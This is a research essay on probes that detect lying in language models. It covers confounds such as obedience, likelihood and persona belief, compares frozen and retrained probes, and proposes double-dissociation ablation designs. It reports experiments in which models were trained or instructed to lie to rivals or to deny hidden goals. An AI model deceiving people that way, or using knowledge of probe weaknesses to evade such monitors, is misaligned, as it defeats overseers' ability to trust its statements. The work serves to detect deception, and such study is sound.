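The remedy is to train the probe on trials in which truth and the prescribed answer differ. In the main experiment, Jayabahu rewarded Gemma 2 9B for playing the game well, until it always lied to rivals and almost always told allies the truth. Jayabahu then trained one probe on ally trials and another on a mix of ally and rival trials. Both probes used the secret bit as the label and read the model's final layer just before it answered.

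On held-out rival trials, the ally-trained probe had an average AUROC of 0.006 across three separately trained copies of the model, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The mixed-trained probe scored 1.000 on all three. The activations still contained information about the secret bit, but the ally-trained probe ranked the rival trials in almost completely reversed order.

The comparison is not quite fair, because the mixed-trained probe had 700 training examples and the ally-trained probe had only about 350. Jayabahu did not repeat it with equal numbers, so the experiment shows that the bit can be recovered but not how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels. More ally trials would probably not have corrected a probe whose predictions were so consistently reversed, but this is untested.

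The mixed-trained probe is also not simply the ally-trained probe reversed. Reversal would put the two directions 180° apart, but in four of the trained models they were only 54° to 58° apart at the final layer. In earlier layers the ally-trained probe ranked rival trials perfectly too, which fits Mallen and colleagues' finding that middle layers are more reliable.

A simpler explanation for the perfect score is that the probe reads a stored copy of the prompt, which states the secret bit. Jayabahu tested this with prompts that make the model work out the bit. For example, a prompt might say that queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and that the bit is 1 if P holds fewer. In a Gemma model that followed written instructions to lie to rivals, the mixed-trained probe did no better than guessing up to layer 16 of 42, but reached 1.000 by layer 24. When the prompt stated the bit, a probe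 could read it by layer 4. The delay suggests that the later signal is not a copy of a word in the prompt.

But this model lied on only about half of the rival trials, and three attempts to train a model on the harder version using rewards failed. No model has yet been shown to lie reliably about something it had to infer while a probe recovers the truth. A probe can also read information that the model doesn't use, and adding the mixed-trained direction to the activations generally changed answers less than adding the ally-trained one.

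A truth probe is also only part of a lie detector. It classifies a statement as true or false, and someone still has to compare that result with what the model said.

Jayabahu does not claim that perfect aliasing explains the low scores in other studies, such as the 0.374 that Natarajan and colleagues found for the instruction-pair probe on MASK's known facts. But Natarajan and colleagues did find a similar contrast. When they trained a probe on part of each test dataset and tested it on the rest, it scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. So lies and honest answers were easy to separate in nearly every dataset, even where the instruction-pair probe did badly. However, a probe trained and tested on the same dataset can also use any confound in it.

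### Correct answers and answers the model thinks are correct

The ambiguity also arises outside artificial games. A model usually judges its own answers correctly, so a probe trained on correctness may instead detect the model's opinion of its answer. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, looked for cases where the model's opinion was wrong. Four models answered each of a set of questions about maths and film actors eight times. When a model gave both right and wrong answers to a question, Lu picked one of each and asked the model whether it believed each was correct.

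We can use the model's confident replies to sort the answers into four groups: correct and endorsed, correct and rejected, wrong and endorsed, and wrong and rejected. A correctness signal should rank the correct answers that the model rejects above the wrong answers that it endorses, while a signal of the model's own judgement should do the opposite. Lu computed a direction by subtracting the average activation for wrong answers from the average for correct ones, without using the model's judgements. When Lu applied the direction from one subject to the other, it followed the model's judgement in all eight comparisons.

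With four groups, researchers can also estimate the two effects separately. If each term stands for a group's average activation, the direction for self-judgement is:

½ × [(correct, endorsed − correct, rejected) + (wrong, endorsed − wrong, rejected)]

Both brackets compare endorsed with rejected answers while holding correctness fixed. Swapping endorsement and correctness gives a direction for correctness. In every model, the self-judgement direction had an AUROC above 0.5 when transferred from maths to films and from films to maths, while the correctness direction always scored below 0.5.

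This could help with lie detection, since whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes and not on the facts. But Lu selected questions that the models answered inconsistently and then kept only confident judgements, so this finding may not hold for facts that a model knows well.

### Frozen and refitted probes

Researchers often want to know whether a signal changes between prompts or during the model's training. They can train a new probe for each condition or use one fixed probe for all of them. If they retrain the probe, a drop in its score may come from a change in the model's activations or in the probe itself.

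Jayabahu compared the two approaches on Llama 3.1 8B, using 15 wordings of the instruction to lie to rivals, one of which served as the reference. Probes retrained on each of the other 14 wordings' ally trials had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 for truth on that wording's rival trials. A single frozen probe, trained on the reference wording, had AUROCs from 0.875 to 1.000 on the same trials.

The strictest wording told the model to apply the rule to every request from a rival without exception. With this wording, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986 on the same trials. Both had classified held-out ally trials perfectly, so the usual check on a probe gave no sign that they would disagree. A researcher using only retrained probes might have reported that strict instructions make a model conceal the truth.

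Differences in behaviour do not explain the spread. The model lied to rivals about 80% of the time under both the strictest wording and the reference wording, but a probe trained on the reference wording scored 0.998 on that wording. The retrained probes' scores differed by a median of 0.335 across all 12 pairs of wordings with similar lying rates. The frozen probe's scores differed by a median of 0.025 across the ten pairs in which it had scored both wordings.

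A frozen probe is not always the better choice. When Jayabahu applied a mixed-trained probe from the game with a stated bit to the version with an inferred bit, its AUROC fell as low as 0.282 on one model, although retrained probes reached 1.000. With only the frozen probe, a researcher could have wrongly concluded that the truth was unreadable. It helps to report both scores because a frozen probe tests whether the same direction still works, while a retrained one tests whether any linear direction does.

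When a probe scores differently on two models, the gap may reflect how well each model performs the task rather than whether its deception was learned or instructed. On Llama 3.1 8B, an ally-trained probe scored 0.000 after reward training but at least 0.985 when the model was only following instructions to lie. The instructed model was also worse at the game, lying to rivals only 73.5% of the time and sometimes giving allies the wrong answer. In eight pairs from other model families in which both the reward-trained and instructed versions played perfectly, ally-trained probes scored 0.000 on both.

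### When being told to lie coincides with lying

Instruction-pair probes have a related problem, because their labels record the instruction and not whether the model lied. If a dataset contains each question once with an honest instruction and once with a deceptive one, the two labels agree on this share of the trials:

agreement = ½ × [(1 − lying rate under the honest instruction) + lying rate under the deceptive instruction]

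A perfectly obedient model never lies under the honest instruction and always lies under the deceptive one. The agreement between the instruction label and the lie label is then 1, so the trials can't show which label a probe follows. In Jayabahu's game, Llama 3.1 8B lied 11.8% of the time under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one. The agreement was therefore ½ × (0.882 + 0.688), or 0.785, and the labels differed on about a fifth of the trials, which can be used to test which one a probe follows.

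The most useful trials are those in which the model is instructed to deceive but tells the truth. Jayabahu trained each probe on the final layer of a Gemma model, using four wordings of the instructions, and tested it on a fifth. Only two of the held-out wordings produced at least 25 lies and 25 truthful answers. The AUROC for ranking lies above truthful answers was 0.607 on one of these wordings and 0.080 on the other, where the probe nearly always ranked truthful answers higher. The two probes had different training data, but a signal of lying should not reverse when the wording changes.

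This test needs truthful answers given despite an instruction to deceive, and obedient models rarely give them. If a model disobeys the instruction 1% of the time, collecting 25 truthful answers takes about 2,500 trials. One Qwen model obeyed on all 1,490 trials, so the test could not be run on it. Separating lying from obedience may therefore require weaker instructions, or a situation that gives the model an incentive to lie without telling it to.

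### True and false answers under the same persona

Von Klinski and colleagues applied this kind of test to ordinary factual questions. They gave models system prompts describing 15 anti-factual personas, whose beliefs contradict established facts. The personas include real-life types such as a flat-earther and an astrologer, fictional characters such as a wizard from the Harry Potter books, and historical figures such as an astronomer who believes that the Sun circles the Earth. The prompts describe the persona but do not dictate answers.

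Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B answered each question twice, once as the persona and once as a helpful assistant. The researchers kept the 1,486 questions on which every model gave the correct answer as the assistant and clearly contradicted it as the persona, for a total of 8,916 responses. One researcher checked the final set by hand.

In this form, the dataset has a confound, since every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true one follows the assistant prompt. A probe that detected only the prompt would get a perfect score. The researchers therefore also placed both answers under the persona prompt. In one example, the prompt describes a staunch conspiracy theorist, and the question is whether the 1969 Moon landing took place on a film set. The probe has to rank the assistant's statement that the landing was real above the persona's claim that the government faked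 it.

Giving true and false answers the same prompt removes the prompt as a cue but reverses two others, obedience and likelihood. After a persona prompt, the false answer stays in character and is also the more probable text. A probe that tracks obedience or likelihood should therefore score below 0.5, which is worse than chance.

The researchers also placed both answers under the assistant prompt to check whether inserting answers under an unfamiliar prompt was itself the problem. On Llama, the instruction-pair probe scored 0.862 when each answer kept its original prompt, 0.819 when both followed the assistant prompt, and 0.438 when both followed the persona prompt. The probe therefore still worked on inserted answers, but only when the true answer was also the obedient and more likely one.

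### Setting truth against likelihood, belief and obedience

To find out which confounds were responsible, von Klinski and colleagues built three small datasets, each of which sets truth against one candidate.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) already addressed the concern about likelihood. For simple statements that a city is in a certain country, truth correlated at 0.85 with the probability LLaMA 2 70B gave the text. For the same statements with "not" added, the correlation was −0.63, because the model gives "France" a high probability after "The city of Paris is not in", even though that makes the statement false. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on both kinds of statement together, so that relying on likelihood would help a probe classify one kind but hurt it on the other.

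Von Klinski and colleagues reversed the relationship between truth and probability with a quiz that awards points for wrong answers. After 16 rounds, most of which the model has answered wrongly, it is much more likely to give another wrong answer than a right one. The true answer was less probable in every pair.

For persona belief, the system prompt describes a character called Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt allows the reply to agree or disagree with her. The model can therefore answer 42 without breaking any instruction, but that answer contradicts the belief of the character it is playing.

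The compliance dataset is the bracket test described earlier, in which the correct sum breaks the formatting rule and the wrong sum follows it. Some prompts require square brackets and others round ones, so a preference for one shape cannot explain the results.

The researchers tested eight probes from earlier work and a chat-format version of one of them. The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for six of these and a new probe. A higher AUROC means the probe more often rates a true answer as more honest than a false one.

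| What the probe learned from | Each answer under its own prompt | Both under the persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction pairs | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Stories in which a character has a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| True and false facts, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
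| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| The answers "yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues' training data | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three confound tests, and all but one scored below 0.5 on compliance. The exception scored 0.956 there but ranked answers backwards on the original persona data (0.196) and on persona belief (0.000), so it hardly counts as a truth probe.

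The probe trained on honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt did almost as well when both answers shared the persona prompt. It could not have learned to tell honest replies from dishonest ones by their prompts. But in its training data, the honest replies repeated information from the system prompt and the dishonest ones contradicted it, which may be why the probe did worst of all on compliance.

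A probe can respond to truth and still score below 0.5 on compliance. Suppose that being true raises an answer's score by 1 point and following the format raises it by 2. A true answer that follows the format then scores 3 points higher than a false answer that breaks it. But in the bracket test, the wrong sum scores higher because it gains 2 points for following the format, while the correct sum gains only 1 for being true. To measure both effects, the researchers would also need correct sums in the required brackets and wrong sums in the forbidden ones, as in Lu's four-group design.

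The failure on compliance is also less severe on some models than on Llama. On Gemma 3, the probe trained on paired replies scored 0.989, and on Gemma 4 three of the earlier probes scored above 0.79. The same training data can therefore produce a badly confounded probe on one model and a much better one on another, so a probe needs to be retested on every model it is used on.

### Building the conflict into the training data

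Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe on facts about cities, Spanish vocabulary and the symbols of chemical elements. Some of the training examples are affirmative and negated statements, as in Marks and Tegmark's data. In the rest, which are new, the system prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer. In one example, the model is told always to answer "No" and is then asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers insert both possible answers and label "Yes" as honest, although it disobeys the instruction.

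They confirmed that the models gave more than 99% of the probability to the obedient false answer. The true answer in these examples is therefore neither the obedient one nor the likely one, so a probe that relied on obedience or likelihood would get them wrong. This method changes the examples the probe learns from, whereas dual-goal tuning corrects the weights of an already trained neural predictor.

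The new examples seem to account for most of the improvement. When the researchers added them to the chat-format fact probe's training data, which still covered only cities and vocabulary, the probe's score rose from 0.105 to 1.000 on compliance and from 0.885 to 0.975 under the shared persona prompt.

The perfect scores on the confound tests are weak evidence that the probe detects lies. In both the training data and the compliance test, an instruction favours a false answer, and the true answer breaks that instruction. Passing the compliance test therefore shows that the training worked as planned, but gives little evidence about confounds that the researchers had not thought of. The persona-belief test is more independent of the training data, which contain no characters with private beliefs. However, three earlier probes also scored 1.000 on it with Llama, so it was not a hard test for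 that model.

The score of 0.976 under the shared persona prompt is more informative because the probe was never trained on personas. Its training answers were textbook facts or just "Yes" or "No", while the test contains free-form sentences about astrology, cholera or the Moon landing. The probe also did well on the other models, scoring 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on Gemma 4, although the probe trained on paired replies was slightly better on Gemma 3 (0.934). Its weakest results were for fictional characters, including 0.693 for the wizard on Gemma 3. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that facts about well-documented fictional worlds may be entangled with real facts inside the model.

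The shared-prompt test is not entirely independent of the training either, because it also uses cases where truth conflicts with obedience and likelihood, the two confounds that the new examples target. It mainly shows that the correction carries over to quite different material.

### A probe that passed the confound tests and still failed

For their "Did you lie?" probe, Cooney and colleagues instruct a model to be honest or deceptive, let it answer a question about a city, and then ask whether it lied. The probe reads the activations at the model's yes-or-no reply because they expect the question to make a lie more prominent inside the model.

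On Gemma 4, this probe passed all three confound tests, scoring 1.000 on likelihood, 1.000 on persona belief and 0.990 on compliance. It also scored 1.000 on the persona answers under their original prompts. But when the true answer and the persona's false answer both followed the persona prompt, its AUROC was 0.171, meaning it usually ranked the falsehood as more honest than the truth.

Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably more confounds to find. One possible confound is that the model is still in character when it gets the follow-up question. A flat-earther who had just said that the Earth is round might well feel dishonest. The persona-belief test may have missed this because it only mentions a belief about one sum and leaves the model free to contradict it, whereas the full personas shape everything the model says.

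Another weakness is that the probe's median balanced accuracy was only 0.65 on Cooney and colleagues' models with verified hidden beliefs, although it outperformed the other detectors that did not read the model's reasoning. Passing a set of confound tests therefore rules out little beyond the confounds in those tests, on that model.

### Contradicting the assistant's belief is not the same as deceiving

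Von Klinski and colleagues trained a probe to detect statements that contradict the model's default belief, meaning what the model consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. By this definition, a model playing a flat-earther lies whenever it stays in character, even if the user asked for the role-play. The researchers chose the definition for safety reasons, because users see the same false claim whatever the model's reason for making it. But a probe that succeeds by this standard will flag false statements made in role-play and miss true but misleading answers like Mary's.

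The persona data also confound truth with belief. The researchers discarded every question that the assistant got wrong, so its belief and the facts agree on every question that remains. A probe that tracked objective truth would therefore get the same score as one that tracked the model's belief. Questions on which the assistant is consistently mistaken would distinguish the two probes.

Testing for deceptive intent requires another comparison, in which the words and the model's belief stay the same and only the aim changes. For example, a model might write the flat-earther's speech for a user who has asked for a play, and then give the same speech to a user who wants to know the shape of the Earth. None of the persona tests include such pairs. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to matching the wording. Its probe separated one model's false denial of a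 hidden goal from another model's honest denial of the same goal with an AUROC of 0.995, but the two models differ in their training as well as in their honesty.

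## Double dissociation: what it proves and how to build one for deception

Even a probe that passes every confound test might detect information that the model does not use when it lies, or uses just as much when it writes a story. To find out, researchers have to change the signal and see which behaviours change with it. Neuropsychologists reason similarly from brain injuries. The pattern they value most is the double dissociation, in which one injury impairs task A but not task B, and another impairs B but not A.

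### Two patients with opposite memory problems

The idea comes from the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, as Davies explains in *Double Dissociation* (2010). In 1955, Teuber was writing about how damage to the temporal lobes makes it harder to tell things apart by sight. Finding that touch was unaffected would not show that the temporal lobes were specifically visual, because sight might be more vulnerable to damage there. Teuber therefore wanted evidence that damage elsewhere in the brain could impair touch and spare sight.

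Two patients with memory problems are a classic example of a double dissociation. After surgeons removed parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides of his brain, HM could no longer form lasting memories of new events. But his short-term memory was intact, and he could repeat six digits in order or five in reverse. KF had the opposite problem after a head injury damaged his left parietal lobe. He could recall only the first of two digits, but he scored normally on tests of learning new material.

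In the 1960s, the dominant theory was that information reached long-term memory through short-term memory. HM's case fits this theory if the surgery removed something that only long-term memory needs. KF's case does not fit, because under the theory his faulty short-term memory should have impaired his long-term memory too. When Elizabeth Warrington first described KF to her colleague Tim Shallice, he told her that such a patient was theoretically impossible. The case moved psychologists towards theories in which information can also reach long-term memory without passing through short-term memory.

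### Why a single dissociation is weak evidence

A single dissociation may only mean that one task is harder than the other. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of someone with a damaged knee who can walk normally but has trouble running. Both use the knee, but running demands more of it. Shallice's example, in a 1988 book, is a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. This doesn't show that the brain has a separate system for each.

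An experiment on lying could go wrong in the same way. Suppose researchers remove a direction from a language model's activations, and the model stops lying in a bargaining game but still answers simple factual questions correctly. The direction might be specific to lying, but deceiving a bargaining partner also takes more planning than recalling a fact, so almost any mild damage might have the same effect.

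### What a crossover rules out

Two injuries produce a crossover when patients with the first do worse on task A than patients with the second, but better on task B. A crossover rules out the explanation that both tasks depend on a single resource and differ only in difficulty.

To prove this, let p be the amount of the resource left after an injury, and let performance on the two tasks be A = f(p) and B = g(p). Assume that more of the resource never worsens performance on either task, so neither f nor g decreases as p rises. The two injuries leave amounts p₁ and p₂, and a crossover means that A₁ < A₂ and B₁ > B₂.

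1. Since A₁ < A₂ and f never falls as p rises, p₁ must be smaller than p₂.
2. Since p₁ is smaller than p₂ and g never falls as p rises, B₁ cannot be greater than B₂.
3. But a crossover requires B₁ > B₂, so a single resource cannot produce one.

The proof requires comparing the two patients on each task, not just comparing the two tasks within each patient. Suppose a mildly injured patient scores 95% on task A and 70% on task B, while a severely injured patient scores 10% and 40%. Each patient does better on a different task, which looks like a double dissociation, but the mildly injured patient outscores the other on both. Damage to a single resource can explain these scores if performance on A withstands mild damage and then collapses, while performance on B declines steadily. In *Wanted*, Crawford, Garthwaite and Gray (2003) propose requiring a significant difference between a patient's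 two scores before calling the pattern a dissociation. This guards against chance differences, but the scores in the example could still meet the requirement.

A single resource can also mimic a double dissociation when one intervention lowers it and another raises it. Let A = min(1, 2p) and B = max(0, 2p − 1), and start from p = 0.5:

| Resource p | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
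| 0.5 (start) | 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |

Because A starts at its maximum and B at its minimum, lowering p changes only A and raising it changes only B. A researcher who weakened one signal in a model and strengthened another could see this pattern and wrongly report two separate mechanisms. There is no crossover, because performance is better at p = 0.75 than at p = 0.25 on both tasks. Researchers can avoid this mistake by starting both behaviours at a middling rate and using two interventions that each weaken a signal.

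If both injuries lower performance from the same starting point, and each leaves performance on the other task unchanged, there must be a crossover. But real scores are noisy, and clinicians count any score within a normal range as "spared", so it is safer to test for the crossover directly.

### Reversed association

The proof assumes that having more of the resource never hurts, but some traits help with one task and interfere with another. An obedient model might be more willing to write fiction on request and less willing to lie to its user. Weakening obedience would then reduce fiction and increase lying, while strengthening it would do the opposite. The two interventions would produce a crossover even though both changed the same trait.

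Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, proposed a stronger test called reversed association. It requires two findings:

- Between some pair of conditions, performance on both tasks changes in the same direction.
- Between some other pair, performance rises on one task and falls on the other.

Suppose a single process affects each task in a consistent direction. If it helps both tasks, their scores can never move in opposite directions, and if it helps one and hurts the other, their scores can never move in the same direction. So a single process of this kind cannot produce both findings. In the obedience example, the fiction and lying scores would always move in opposite directions, so the experiment would not find a reversed association.

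*Beyond Existence* (Kadlec and van Rooij, 2003) shows that reversed association also has limits, because it does not prove that two processes are independent. Suppose performance on one task is p₁ + p₂, but the first process completely determines the second, with p₂ = −p₁². Performance is then p₁ − p₁², which rises until p₁ reaches 0.5 and then falls. If performance on the other task rises with p₁, the two scores move together when p₁ is below 0.5 and in opposite directions when it is above 0.5.

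The assumption about direction could easily fail in a language model. A small push along a direction in the model's activations might make it lie more, while a large one might garble its answers so badly that it stops lying. Testing several strengths would reveal such a reversal.

### A double dissociation without separate modules

Many psychologists took double dissociations as evidence of separate modules, not just as evidence against a single resource. In 1995, David Plaut tested this inference with an artificial neural network. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes the experiment and two patients with the kind of reading problem it simulated. One patient, CAV, could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones. The other, PW, could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones.

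The network had learned to produce the meanings and then the sounds of 40 words from their spelling. It had no separate parts for abstract and concrete words, but it did have "clean-up" units, which helped it settle on the exact meaning of a word. Cutting connections that carried information forward from the spelling mostly harmed performance on abstract words, while cutting connections to the clean-up units mostly harmed performance on concrete ones. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that the concrete words had more features of meaning, so they benefited more from the clean-up units and depended less on the forward connections.

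The two sets of connections did have different effects, but the cause was the number of features, which was only correlated with concreteness. A double dissociation between lying and fiction could also come from a correlated property. If the lies were short and the stories long, for example, one intervention might affect short answers and the other long ones.

Malharin and colleagues found that damage to a single set of connections can be enough to produce a double dissociation. They trained ten simpler networks, made ten copies of each, and deleted random connections between spelling and meaning. Most copies became worse at abstract words than at concrete ones, but at every level of damage some became worse at concrete words than at abstract ones. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, argue that such cases in their own network are just the tails of a bell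 curve. Anyone who examines enough random injuries and picks the most extreme cases will find a double dissociation.

Researchers who test thousands of components in a language model and report the two most selective ones run the same risk unless they measure the effects on fresh examples.

Defenders of double dissociation have several replies. One, from Bullinaria, is that in a small network a single unit can matter so much that it acts almost like a module. In his simulations, these double dissociations disappeared, leaving only single ones, when networks had tens or even hundreds of times as many units as the task required. Language models are far larger than these networks, but size may not fully prevent the problem, since *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) cites findings that removing a handful of critical neurons can reduce a model's output to repetitive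 noise.

Bullinaria thinks the dispute over Plaut's result is mainly about the word "module", because everyone agrees that the two sets of connections contribute differently to the two kinds of word. Davies replies that double dissociation was never meant as a logical proof of separate modules, and that it supports whichever theory best explains it, as other scientific evidence does. For example, KF's case counted against the one-route theory of memory even though other explanations were conceivable. Chater (2003) is more sceptical and thinks each case has to be judged on its merits, alongside other evidence.

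The argument about modules matters less for deception than it might seem, because a signal could be specific to deception even if it were spread across the whole model and shared neurons with many other signals.

### A two-by-two experiment on deception

The simplest double dissociation for deception needs two candidate signals and two behaviours. Open fiction is a good comparison for lying, because the model says things it believes to be false in both cases, but fiction does not try to mislead anyone. The experiment could work as follows:

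1. Choose facts that the model consistently gets right when asked neutrally.
2. To elicit lies, place the model in a game where it gains if another player believes something false about one of these facts. To elicit fiction, have a user request a one-line scene in which a character states the same falsehood.
3. Adjust the payoffs and the requests until the model produces the falsehood in about 60% of trials of each kind.
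4. Find a candidate deception signal and a candidate fiction signal using separate data.
5. Remove each candidate, then both together, and then random directions for comparison.

The removals should be equally strong. Removing a direction changes the model more if activations vary more along it. Researchers could match the removals by the average size of the change in activations, or by how much worse the model becomes at predicting ordinary text. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) recommends matching by text prediction and using lesions of several sizes. Its main lesion damaged text prediction so severely that general breakdown might explain part of the result.

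Researchers also have to check that the change in behaviour is a change in lying. In *Rift* (2026), adding a direction made a model write incoherent, fiction-like text, such as "Snowfall" in place of Everest. The scoring counted this as lying in all eight cases because it only checked that the correct word was missing. Answers should count as lies only if they state a plausible falsehood. Researchers also need to repeat the neutral questions after each removal, because a model that can no longer recall a fact can't lie about it.

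Another check is to tell the model that the other player already knows the truth. A model that lies to mislead should then have less reason to lie. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) found that behaviour can look deceptive without the proposed deceptive mechanism, but also that what the recipient knows can causally affect a model's preference for deceiving them.

The numbers in the next table are invented to show what a successful result might look like.

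| Signal removed | Lies for gain | Falsehoods in fiction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| Candidate deception signal | 20% | 57% |
| Candidate fiction signal | 56% | 18% |
| Both candidates | 17% | 16% |
| Random direction | 59% | 59% |

The interaction measures how far the effect of switching from one removal to the other differs between the behaviours. If L is the rate of lying, F is the rate of falsehoods in fiction, and the subscripts d and f show whether the deception or fiction candidate is missing:

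interaction = (L_d − F_d) − (L_f − F_f) = (20 − 57) − (56 − 18) = −75 percentage points

To establish a crossover, researchers need to show not only a significant interaction but also that lying is rarer without the deception candidate than without the fiction candidate (20% against 56%), and that the reverse holds for fiction (57% against 18%). With 400 independent trials per cell, each difference has a standard error of about 3 points, so both are clear. The table also contains a reversed association, because removing both candidates lowers both behaviours.

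It is harder to show that fiction was unaffected. Removing the deception candidate lowered the fiction rate by 3 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 4. Researchers could conclude only that any effect on fiction is much smaller than the 40-point fall in lying.

The next table shows the patterns that rival explanations might produce, again with invented numbers and starting rates of 60%. Each cell gives the rate of lying, then the rate of falsehoods in fiction.

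| Explanation | Deception candidate removed | Fiction candidate removed | Crossover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate drives deception, the other fiction | 20%, 57% | 56%, 18% | Yes |
| Both candidates drive saying false things in general | 24%, 24% | 27%, 27% | No |
| Both removals cause general damage, and lying is more fragile | 10%, 50% | 50%, 55% | No |
| The deception candidate drives saying false things, the other only fiction | 22%, 30% | 57%, 18% | Yes |
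| The deception candidate drives the pursuit of gain, the other fiction | 20%, 57% | 56%, 18% | Yes |

General damage produces an interaction of −35 points here, which could easily be significant, but no crossover. If the deception candidate drives all false statements, there is a crossover, but removing the candidate cuts fiction by half. In that case the candidate is not specific to deception, even though the two behaviours do not depend on a single resource.

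A signal that drives the pursuit of gain would produce exactly the same results as one that drives deception, because only the lying task offers a reward. To tell them apart, researchers need a third behaviour that is selfish but honest, such as stating a preference in the control game of Lee and colleagues. Removing the candidate signal should make selfish preferences rarer if it drives the pursuit of gain, but leave them roughly unchanged if it drives deception.

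### What ablation has shown about separable abilities

Ablation means removing a direction or a component from a model's computation. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) used it to look for separate abilities in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The 46 tasks covered language and formal, physical and social reasoning.

For each task, they wrote pairs of similar prompts with different correct answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". They then estimated how much each neuron contributed to the answer:

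attribution = (activation on the original prompt − activation on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient measures how much a small change in the neuron's activation changes the model's preference for the right answer. A neuron therefore gets a large score only if its activation differs between the prompts and affects the answer. The researchers selected the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, replaced their activations with those from the alternative prompt, and measured how much accuracy fell on every other task.

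| Source of the ablated neurons | Accuracy drop, other tasks in the same domain | Accuracy drop, tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

These effects are selective in both directions, as a double dissociation requires, although the last column averages over three domains, so it doesn't show each pair separately. Average accuracy before ablation was similar across the domains, at 81% to 85%, so different starting points are unlikely to explain the pattern. When the researchers ablated language neurons, the models made grammatical errors but mostly reasoned as before. Ablating physical-reasoning neurons made the models draw wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences.

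The result makes it plausible that a language model could have a separable signal for deception. But lying and fiction both use language and often require reasoning about other people, so they are much more alike than grammar and arithmetic are. Social reasoning also separated less clearly, which is another reason for caution because lying presumably relies on it.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, got more mixed results with ten tasks and five models. They looked for circuits, the small parts of a model that are enough to perform a task. Circuits for grammar and similar tasks overlapped little with circuits for tasks such as reasoning, but they also overlapped little with each other, so the low overlap was not evidence of a single language system. When the researchers tested how well each circuit performed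 the other tasks, however, the expected division between the two kinds of task did appear.

An experiment on deception could run into the same problem if it used only one lying task and one fiction task. The candidate signals might be specific to those two tasks rather than to lying and fiction in general. With several tasks of each kind, researchers could check whether removing a signal found on one lying task also reduces lying on the others.

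Hanna and colleagues also warn against setting activations to zero, a common way to ablate them. Activations are rarely zero in normal use, so zeroing them may make a model fail by putting it in an unfamiliar state, even if the ablated component doesn't matter for the task. Replacing activations with those from another example avoids this problem.

*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) shows how to separate the effects of the kind of damage from the effects of its amount. The researchers zeroed weights in five small models and scored 112,426 outputs for symptoms modelled on aphasia, the loss of language abilities after brain damage. Damage to the attention parts, which move information between tokens, produced symptoms in 56.8% of responses, and damage to the feed-forward parts, which process each token separately, did so in 59.4%. But the mix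 of symptoms differed. Attention damage disproportionately affected fluency and the sound structure of words, while feed-forward damage led to vague or off-topic answers. The difference remained when the researchers compared lesions with a similar total number of symptoms.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* searched for sets of attention heads (components of a model's attention layers) whose removal made the model's speech resemble a chosen type of aphasia. The best method succeeded in 38 of 42 settings, but the sets for different types overlapped substantially. Different symptoms can therefore come from lesions that share many components.

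### The evidence on deception so far

No published study seems to show a double dissociation between deception and something that merely accompanies it, in brains or language models. The closest studies either provide parts of one or dissociate related behaviours instead.

*The Point of No Return* (2026) intervened on attention heads to make models less likely to write sentences that commit them to deceiving. In one 7-billion-parameter model, replacing the activations of selected heads reduced this likelihood by 57.6%, compared with 10.4% for random heads and 12.4% for other heads matched by layer. The paper selected the heads on one bluffing task and kept them fixed for all evaluations, so picking the most extreme results cannot explain the effect. However, activations from shuffled donor examples still produced a 32.5% reduction, so part of the effect may not depend on what the replacement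 activations contain. A double dissociation would also require showing that these heads have little effect on fiction, and finding other heads that affect fiction but have little effect on deception.

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) explicitly adopts the double-dissociation standard, but applies it to two kinds of sycophancy, agreeing with a user about facts and agreeing about opinions. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) also argues that different sycophantic behaviours are causally separable. Both studies address whether sycophancy is a single thing, not whether a signal responds only to deception or also to what accompanies it.

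Other work points to shared mechanisms. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) argues that sycophancy and lying share a circuit. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* found that directions from instructed deception could induce or suppress spontaneous deception, and vice versa. This result is consistent with a deception-specific signal, which should affect both kinds of lie, but it does not show whether the same directions would also change fiction or selfish honesty.

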